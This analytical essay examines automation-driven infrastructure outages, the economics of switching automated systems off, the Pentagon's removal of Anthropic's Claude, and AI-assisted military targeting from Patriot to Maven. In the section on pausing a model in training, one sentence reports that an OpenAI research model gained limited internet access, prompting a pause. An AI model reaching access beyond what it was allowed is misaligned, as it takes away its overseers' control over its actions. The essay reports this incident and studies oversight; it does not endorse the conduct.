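Probably the most serious cloud outage of 2026 began on 12 November, when most users of Microsoft's business email service lost access to their mailboxes. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Since July, software on the gateway servers that handle incoming connections had contained an unnoticed defect. On the day of the outage, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was unavailable, and traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, had shifted onto the gateway just as North American use peaked. Microsoft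 (2026) reported that this combination would normally have been harmless, but that the defect made servers unresponsive under the heavier load. The service automatically redistributed traffic as capacity disappeared, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were not responding.

Redistributing traffic is sensible until the remaining servers are nearly full. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850. If one fails, the other nine handle about 94 each. If two fail, the remaining eight receive about 106 each and start to fail as well. Each time one does, automatic redistribution adds to the load on the others, until all ten have failed. The overloaded power lines in Ohio failed for a similar reason.

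The outage affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Resellers of Microsoft's services estimated that their customers lost millions of dollars.

About four hours after Microsoft's service recovered, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control US air traffic between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 until 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, blamed two incompatible types of router. Moving one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the conflict worse, and the network received more messages than it could handle. The FAA counted 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Airlines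 cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Officials had no evidence of a link to the Microsoft outage.

AI services also fail on their own, and their customers may find it harder to switch. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini was unavailable or unreliable for about seven hours on 10 June and took almost 15 hours to recover fully. According to ThousandEyes, a monitoring company cited by CRN, ordinary web services can usually move to other computers, but AI models need specialised chips that are expensive and scarce. If a large AI supplier failed and its customers all turned to a rival, they could overload it.

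### Where AI is entering US infrastructure

None of these cascades required AI, but infrastructure companies are now adding it to systems with the same weaknesses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. An AI error at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, they write, but one at a utility might cut off power or water.

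Advisory AI gives an operator a forecast, a warning or a proposed setting and leaves the decision to her, while operating AI opens a valve or changes a battery's output itself. If advisory AI at a waterworks proposes ten times the right dose of chlorine, the operator has a chance to refuse, but if operating AI sets that dose, the town relies on a limit built into the pump or an independent alarm.

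Companies use AI both to advise staff and to control equipment. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes utilities that use AI to balance loads and detect unusual behaviour in the grid, and transport systems that use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes uses ranging from dashboards for control-room staff to managing electrical load in real time. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control of equipment, and that some are exploring AI agents at battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security to such operators, and doesn't say how many of them are doing this.

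Limiting software to an advisory role gives less protection than it seems to. FirstEnergy's alarm software only advised operators, but losing it still left them unable to act in time. Advice can also spread an error widely if many utilities buy the same model and their staff tend to follow it, as the students in Skitka's simulator did.

AI that runs infrastructure may also face conditions unlike those it was trained on. A power grid produces plenty of data about ordinary days but very little about collapses. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI built to handle statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. They recommend "bounded autonomy", which limits what such a system may do by itself.

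Pendleton and colleagues stress that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. If a utility balances its grid with AI from a data centre on the same grid, the two depend on each other as the networks in Buldyrev's model do, on a smaller scale. Backup power can keep the data centre running when the grid fails, provided the backup works. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main electricity supply to one of Google's London data centres. Google also found a misconfiguration in the logic of an electrical controller, Haranas reports. The incident affected banks, courts and hospitals, and Google's services had problems for about six hours.

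The Carnegie paper recommends that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations apply to AI the practices that have made other risky technologies more resilient in critical systems. It argues that they must do so now, while investors are spending heavily and before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. It also predicts that AI will displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in if it fails. Lee more concretely advises operators to list everything that depends on AI, ask suppliers what happens if they go out of business, and keep the ability to run without AI.

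Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead its protection. Designation would give the sector access to federal help against attacks, but it would do less about the accidental faults that caused most of the outages described here.

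### Prevention and repair

Automation also prevents failures, but the failures it prevents get much less attention than outages. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of address records for DynamoDB alone, and people updating them by hand would surely make more mistakes. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout also protected lines and generators from damage, so engineers could restart most of them within days. In 2010, an automatic pause stopped the fall in futures prices before any person could have.

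But failures can become less frequent on average and also more severe. Suppose 100 towns each lose their water for one day a year, on different days. They all switch to the same software, which fails everywhere at once for one day every two years. Each town now spends half as many days without water, but on those days none of its neighbours has tankers to lend. Cloud services may be following this pattern. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found better availability overall but worse extreme cases. Customers can usually protect themselves by preparing to switch to another region, but Google and Microsoft both had outages in 2025 that hit several regions at once and probably defeated such plans.

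These disruptions were severe, but so far people have repaired the systems quickly. The AWS outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, Microsoft's about a day, and the stop on flights less than five hours.

But these outages were easier to repair because the equipment was mostly intact, whereas the drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Middle East in March 2026 caused structural damage, and customers had to move their work elsewhere. Engineers also understood the systems well enough to improvise when AWS's procedures didn't cover the problem, though the outage had disabled some of their tools until 1:15 a.m. Repair could take much longer if engineers came to rely on AI to diagnose faults and an outage disabled the AI too.

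## What it takes to switch an automated system off

The AWS and Microsoft outages were accidents. Deliberately switching off a working system that might do harm is harder, because somebody has to accept a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one. The certain loss grows as people come to depend on the system, so fewer warnings are strong enough to justify a shutdown. Managers therefore have less effective control over the system, even though they keep the legal power and the technical means to switch it off.

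### The stopping rule

Stopping a system is worthwhile when

pH > C

where p is the chance that the system will do harm if it keeps running, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the interruption. The smallest chance of harm that justifies a stop is therefore C/H. For a possible loss of $10 billion, a 0.01% chance of harm justifies an interruption that costs $1 million, but an interruption that costs $1 billion needs a 10% chance. The danger and the switch are the same in both cases. People have simply come to depend more on the system, and so they need more evidence before they can sensibly stop it.

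Gathering that evidence takes time. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a software fault will cause the $10 billion loss. An alarm detects 90% of such faults but also sounds 1% of the time when nothing is wrong. If it sounds, the chance of a fault rises to about 8%, so stopping the software is worthwhile if it costs less than about $826 million. The engineers should make the $1 million stop at once, but they need more evidence for the $1 billion stop. If a second, independent alarm of equal accuracy also sounded, the chance would rise to 89%, but the software keeps running while they wait.

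Stopping a system late prevents less harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that once people or other systems have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may not undo the earlier damage. Suppose an interruption costs $1 billion and could prevent a $10 billion loss. It is worth the cost if the chance of that loss is at least 10%, but if half the money is already lost, the chance of losing the rest must be at least 20%.

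The rule assumes that whoever decides cares about the whole loss. If a company would pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion and its customers would bear the rest, the company would gain nothing from a $1 billion interruption, even if the harm were certain. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, and people might reasonably act on a smaller chance than the rule requires when they could never recover from the loss. Estimates of C deserve some suspicion because they often come from the supplier or from staff who would have to carry out the switch.

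### Six things a stop requires

Even when a stop is worth its cost, the organisation has to be able to carry it out. That takes six things:

- **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the fault. FirstEnergy's operators could have cut demand in 2003, but their alarms were dead.
- **Authority.** The people who notice must be able to act or to make someone else act, which those who saw the error in Robodebt could not.
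- **A technical means.** The switch has to reach every copy of the system and whatever else is acting on its outputs.
- **A fallback.** Essential services need another way to continue, and it must not share the fault.
- **Trained people.** Hand-operated valves are little use to a crew that has never turned them.
- **A safe restart.** AWS needed far longer to clear its backlog than to repair the original fault.

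If each of the six independently works 90% of the time, all six work at once only 53% of the time. Automation can help with some of them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an automatic limit can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem, as the futures exchange's five-second pause did in 2010.

### Manual work in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not regain control of it. The attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

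Ukraine's crews could restore power by hand because the breakers still had manual controls, the crews knew how to use them, and the attackers had left the heavy equipment intact. There were also only thirty substations, few enough to visit in an evening. Kim Zetter wrote in *Wired* in March 2016 that many American power systems had no manual backup, so recovery there might take longer. Ukraine's automation recovered much more slowly than its electricity supply. More than two months after the attack, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff were still operating breakers by hand.

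Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, went back to manual work on 19 March 2019 after ransomware locked files across the company. It disconnected its plants from the network, refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups. Meanwhile, staff worked with pen and paper, and the BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help run production lines manually.

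The smelters kept running almost normally. The division that shapes aluminium to customers' specifications, which needed order data as well as working machines, fell to about half its usual output in the first days, and its building-products unit nearly stopped. Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner, or about $40 million, and the total was roughly twice that.

Hydro fell back on both its backups and its retired workers, but only the backups are likely to be there in 15 years. The companies in both cases also faced an easier decision than the one the stopping rule describes. The attackers had already taken the automation away, so the companies had little left to lose by working manually, whereas a utility that switched off software that still seemed to work would be giving up something valuable.

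### Replacing Anthropic's models in the US government

In 2026 the US government tried to remove an AI supplier its staff already relied on. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks and, until early that year, the only one. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, but the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, describing a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leadership over how much it might depend on one software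 provider without an alternative.

Hegseth allowed six months, which would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the deadline slipped. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

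CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Davies would consider exemptions only where "no viable alternative exists." According to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she also told officials to give priority to systems that support nuclear weapons and missile defence. Starting with those systems makes sense if the supplier is the danger, but it also means trying out the replacement first where a failure would matter most.

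Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that exchanging the model itself takes minutes, and quotes a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on classified networks, who called the swap simple. Replacing what people had built around the model was harder. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had made for sifting data, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting platform. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately moved slowly, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting on a settlement.

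The users' experience was also hard to transfer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes even though the new model would make different ones.

Contractors had to find where they were using Claude before they could remove it. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove all of the products by 1 September. Breaking Defense notes that software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that it depends on Anthropic. By mid-August the Air Force had told contractors that they did not have to remove anything for now, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

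The National Security Agency (NSA) never fully stopped using Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the NSA was using it to test American defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. One former official told reporters that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament." Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June allowed a waiver for Mythos. The government had the same formal power over both products, but it removed Claude, which had substitutes, and kept Mythos, which officials thought they could not replace.

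Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon finished replacing Claude. Officials said in August that they had replaced it in close to 100% of the military systems that used the version for classified networks. In September Michael said that the move off Anthropic was about 90% complete and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). But several sources told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). The Pentagon may not have known exactly how much it still depended on Claude.

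According to the BBC, the removal took just over seven months, about a month longer than Hegseth first allowed but much less than Saunders estimated, so the warnings were probably somewhat too gloomy. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he had led the break with Anthropic and had a strong motive to say so.

The test was also fairly easy. The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, and rivals were eager to sell them. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the formal blacklisting. Claude summarised information and had no direct connection to weapons. Seven months is therefore weak evidence of how long the Pentagon would need to stop using AI altogether, or to replace a model that was running equipment.

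The authority to order the removal was in dispute. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic during the summer, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to a later article by Vincent. Staff who delayed the removal had some reason to, since a defeat for the government could force agencies to undo much of it, according to Breaking Defense.

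### Pausing a model in training

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Such a pause may delay a developer's work and leave expensive chips idle, but customers don't yet rely on a model that is still in training, so stopping it interrupts no service and requires no fallback. Withdrawing a released model on which thousands of businesses had built products would do far more damage, much of it to people outside the company.

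### Keeping a stop affordable

A fallback can be valuable even if people rarely use it. Suppose a utility gets one warning a year of a possible $10 billion loss, with a 5% chance that the warning is real. If stopping costs $1 billion, the utility ignores the warning and carries an expected loss of $500 million. If a trained crew and hand-operated valves reduce the cost of stopping to $1 million, it stops every time. The fallback is then worth up to $499 million a year, even though the warning is false in 19 years out of 20 and the crew looks like a waste of money in those years.

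Drills help only if they resemble the emergency. Grid operators keep "black-start" generators, which can start without outside electricity and help restart the rest of the grid. In February 2021 a severe freeze brought the Texas grid within minutes of total collapse. The Wall Street Journal later reported that 9 of its 13 primary black-start generators, and 6 of the 15 backups, had trouble at some point during the freeze. The cold that disabled ordinary power stations also affected these generators, and a test on a mild day would probably have missed this.

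In a staged shutdown, people can find such problems while the old system is still available. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania spent years preparing to leave the Russian-controlled grid that kept their electricity at a steady frequency. Lithuania ran its own grid in isolation for about ten hours in April 2023. In February 2025 all three countries disconnected, ran their combined grid alone for just over a day and then joined the continental European grid, without a blackout. The preparations cost about €1.6 billion, of which the European Union paid roughly three quarters. A staged shutdown would be too slow, however, for a fault that does its damage within minutes.

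Using several suppliers is the Pentagon's main remedy. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of the dispute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum describes an order to bring in models quickly from multiple vendors, and MeriTalk reports that agencies had 120 days to adapt their purchasing rules. A little evidence suggests that this helps. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, told reporters it expected "minimal impacts" from losing a supplier because no part of its work relied on a single language model.

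A second supplier protects against a quarrel or a price rise, but it may share the first one's other weaknesses. Scientific American reports that after a backlash, OpenAI added surveillance limits much like the ones over which Anthropic had lost its place. Two suppliers may also rent the same cloud, and their models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers.

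*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) argues that a firm that replaces purchased software with code written by AI agents owns the code but still depends on an outside AI provider.

The United States dismantled a fallback for satellite timing and then wanted it back. Phone networks, power grids and banks use signals from GPS, the American satellite navigation system, to keep their clocks in step. In 2010 the government closed the fallback, an older navigation system called Loran-C that used ground transmitters, expecting to save $190 million over five years. In January 2016 an error of about 13 microseconds in some GPS signals caused about 12 hours of faults in telecommunications equipment. A government-sponsored study by the research institute RTI International later estimated that losing GPS would cost the country about $1 billion a day. Loran-C would have prevented only part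 of that loss, since it was less accurate and few people still used it.

The US Department of Transportation tested 11 possible backups in 2020 and found that none could do everything GPS does, so it recommended a mixture. Britain committed £71 million in 2025 to eLoran, a modern successor to Loran-C. An earlier study for the British government had estimated that a week without satellite navigation and timing would cost £7.6 billion. If eLoran prevented a tenth of that loss, its expected savings would match the £71 million if the chance of one such week during its lifetime were about 9%.

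A second satellite system is only a partial backup. When Europe's Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers that could also use GPS kept working. But both systems send faint signals on overlapping frequencies, so one jammer can block both.

The US Naval Academy chose a much older fallback, celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the stars. It had dropped its course in the late 1990s because satellites were so much better, but it brought back a few hours of lessons in 2015. A sextant and an accurate clock put a ship within a mile or two of its true position, whereas GPS is accurate to a few metres. The method also needs a clear sky and can't keep a phone network synchronised. But nobody can jam it from the ground, and it costs very little. A few hours of lessons don't make an expert navigator, and the Navy would have to test its officers at sea to find out how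 many could manage without GPS. It could at least learn from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject.

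## Automated targeting and intelligence in war

In combat, the enemy's speed limits how long an officer can spend checking a machine's output, and she may be killed if she takes too long. A strike usually goes through six steps. Sensors detect something, such as a vehicle or a phone signal. Analysts or software identify it, perhaps as a missile launcher. A planner nominates it as a target, an officer approves the strike, a crew fires, and analysts assess what the crew hit.

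Software can advise or decide at any step in targeting. Governments tend to promise that a person will approve the use of force, and public debate concentrates on that step. But an officer who approves a strike on a missile launcher relies on the earlier identification of the target. If software made that identification, and she has neither the time nor the independent information to check it, her approval is a formality, even though she has the authority to refuse.

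### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft in 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March one unit hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

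The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado in May 2004. Patriot's software had compared the aircraft's flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself as friendly, probably because its transponder had lost power. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

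The inquiry described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning separately from its headquarters, not without people. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

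The crew were the humans in the loop, and they could have refused to fire. But almost everything they knew about the object came from the software, and if the software was right, refusing could have gotten them killed.

People had even less control over the second shooting. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers switched from standby to ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

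In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

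### What is known and disputed about Lavender

A Patriot air-defense crew has a minute to decide whether to fire, because a missile may be about to hit them. The officers who reportedly used Lavender, an Israeli system for finding suspected militants in Gaza, faced no such deadline.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Israeli army's Lavender system in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90% of them correct, and the army then approved the system for wide use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly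 to check that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of such officers as a "rubber stamp."

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. Checking that they were men would have caught few of these errors, because the people Lavender reportedly confused with militants included police officers, civil-defence workers and men who shared a militant's name. At twenty seconds each, checking all 37,000 people would take one officer about 206 hours, or five weeks' work. At an hour each, it would have taken about 220 officers a month. The army had just called up some 300,000 reservists and could probably have managed that, so the haste seems to have been a choice about how many people to attack and how soon.

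The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also says its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. The two sides agree that software organised information about suspected militants and that people made the final decision, but disagree about how much checking people did before that decision. Both could be partly right, since an army may require an independent check but accept a 20-second one in practice. The officers are anonymous and are also the source of the 10% error rate, so outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records.

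Those records may be incomplete. Abraham's sources told him that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants marked by the software, to save time. Without these assessments, nobody would learn how often the system was wrong in use.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. One of the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 US strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven.

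Defense One (2026) describes Maven as a collection of tools, including AI models that spot objects in satellite images. It generates targets by comparing public information with classified sources such as military databases, matches the targets with weapons, and assesses the damage afterwards. The table lists it alongside the two earlier systems.

| Step | Patriot and the Tornado | Lavender, by its users' account | Maven |
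|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar | Surveillance of the population | Satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports |
| Identify | Software, using broad criteria | Software, using a score | Software and analysts, using images and databases |
| Nominate | Software shows a threat | Software lists people | Software proposes a target and a weapon |
| Approve | Crew, in about a minute | Officer, in about 20 seconds | Officer, in an unknown time |
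| Fire | Crew | Aircrew | Aircraft, ship or missile crew |
| Assess | Inquiry | Often nobody, for junior targets | Software helps analysts |

If one officer had approved 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours without a break, each would have received about 86 seconds. The real process may have been different. Fifty officers working at the same time would have had about 72 minutes for each target. Planners usually prepare many targets weeks or months before an attack, and one approval may cover several buildings at the same base. But the strikes were probably not spread evenly over the day, so some officers may have had much less time per target than the average.

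Preparing targets early also has a drawback, because a target that an analyst reviewed carefully in January may have changed by the end of February. Time spent on review doesn't guarantee that the information is still correct unless somebody checks it again.

The pace may depend on Maven because it replaces a great deal of labour. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven had matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each person works 12 hours, 2,000 people can spend 24 hours of work on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 can spend about 14 minutes. The staffing of the Iran campaign may have been anywhere between these levels. But a force that has come to rely on 20 people can't return to the old method without slowing down. It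 could strike fewer targets, though commanders in a war may see that as a defeat.

In March, less than a month into the war, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the budget and makes it harder to remove. No one had yet published an inquiry into the war's worst known targeting error.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet, reports 168 deaths in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports 150 to 175 deaths, including at least 123 children. Keating reports more than 150 deaths, mostly of children.

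The Pentagon began an investigation in March. Lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. The public explanations therefore come from leaks. Officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the causes were old intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan adds that the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians, and that the targeting system was doing work that used to take analysts hours.

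The *Los Angeles Times* found that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, from which the system grew, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had been neglected as a career and had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. If he is right, much of the skill was lost before Maven arrived, and the software then let the military attack on a huge scale without rebuilding it.

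Palantir denies that there is evidence its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September 2026. This is compatible with the leaks, because software can work as designed and still present an old record as a valid target, and "too much reliance" is a criticism of the users. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do and that the people may have been unable to keep up. But a supplier chooses whether its product warns users that a record is old. Maven reportedly included Claude, which President Trump had ordered out of the government the day before the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know in June what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to *The Next Web*.

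Palantir later upgraded Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, Keating reports. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

An extra AI check is more useful if it draws on information outside the target database. If one target record in 1,000 were dangerously out of date, 13,000 strikes would include 13 on the wrong place. A check that caught 90% of these errors, perhaps by comparing each record with a recent satellite image, would leave one or two. A check that used only the same database would leave all 13 and might make officers more confident about them. A human reviewer who read only the same record would miss them too, however long the review took.

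*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that after grave harm to civilians, nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit or account publicly for what happened. A working check would therefore have to prevent the next error before it happens.

### An intelligence report about a Chinese ship

The faulty information at Minab was, by most accounts, out of date, but in another case that spring a chatbot produced the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were in the air.

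*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The format was familiar, and readers apparently took the contents for ordinary intelligence.

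Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the material behind the report, found that a chatbot had helped to produce it and called off the boarding. CNN's four sources are anonymous, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear why the officials looked again. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war," though a boarding might have led to no more than a diplomatic dispute.

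The officials had more time than the Patriot crew, because ships are slow and a boarding takes hours to prepare. They also had a strong reason to check, since the ship belonged to a nuclear power. A similar report about one building among 1,000 targets might have received much less scrutiny. Journalists are also more likely to learn of errors that somebody catches than errors nobody notices, so a single near miss is a poor guide to how many false reports are circulating.

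Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the sources. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, better than the report's readers, who may not have known that a machine was involved. A label saying so might have helped them. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

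### The case for delegation

Some threats leave no time for human approval. If a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres a second. A crew might approve a response to one such missile in time, but not to 20 arriving together from different directions. Navies have therefore used guns and missiles with automatic modes for decades. The risk is smaller at sea than it was over Kuwait, as long as friendly aircraft stay away and the automatic mode is on only during an attack.

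In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, often in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs them. Some drones therefore carry software that keeps following a target after the pilot has selected it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack once the link is lost, even if a civilian car pulls up alongside. If the software also searches for a target after losing contact, nobody approves that target.

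Machines might also make fewer mistakes than people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces there, said that headquarters received the target's coordinates about a minute before the crew opened fire. The hospital was on the list of protected sites, but nobody noticed the match. Because software can compare coordinates with a list almost instantly, it would be hard to justify leaving that check to a tired officer.

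These cases more clearly support using machines to check people than letting machines choose targets, where the evidence is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. It found that harm to civilians rose when the US military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, shortly before Project Maven began, and the number of strikes then grew for several years.

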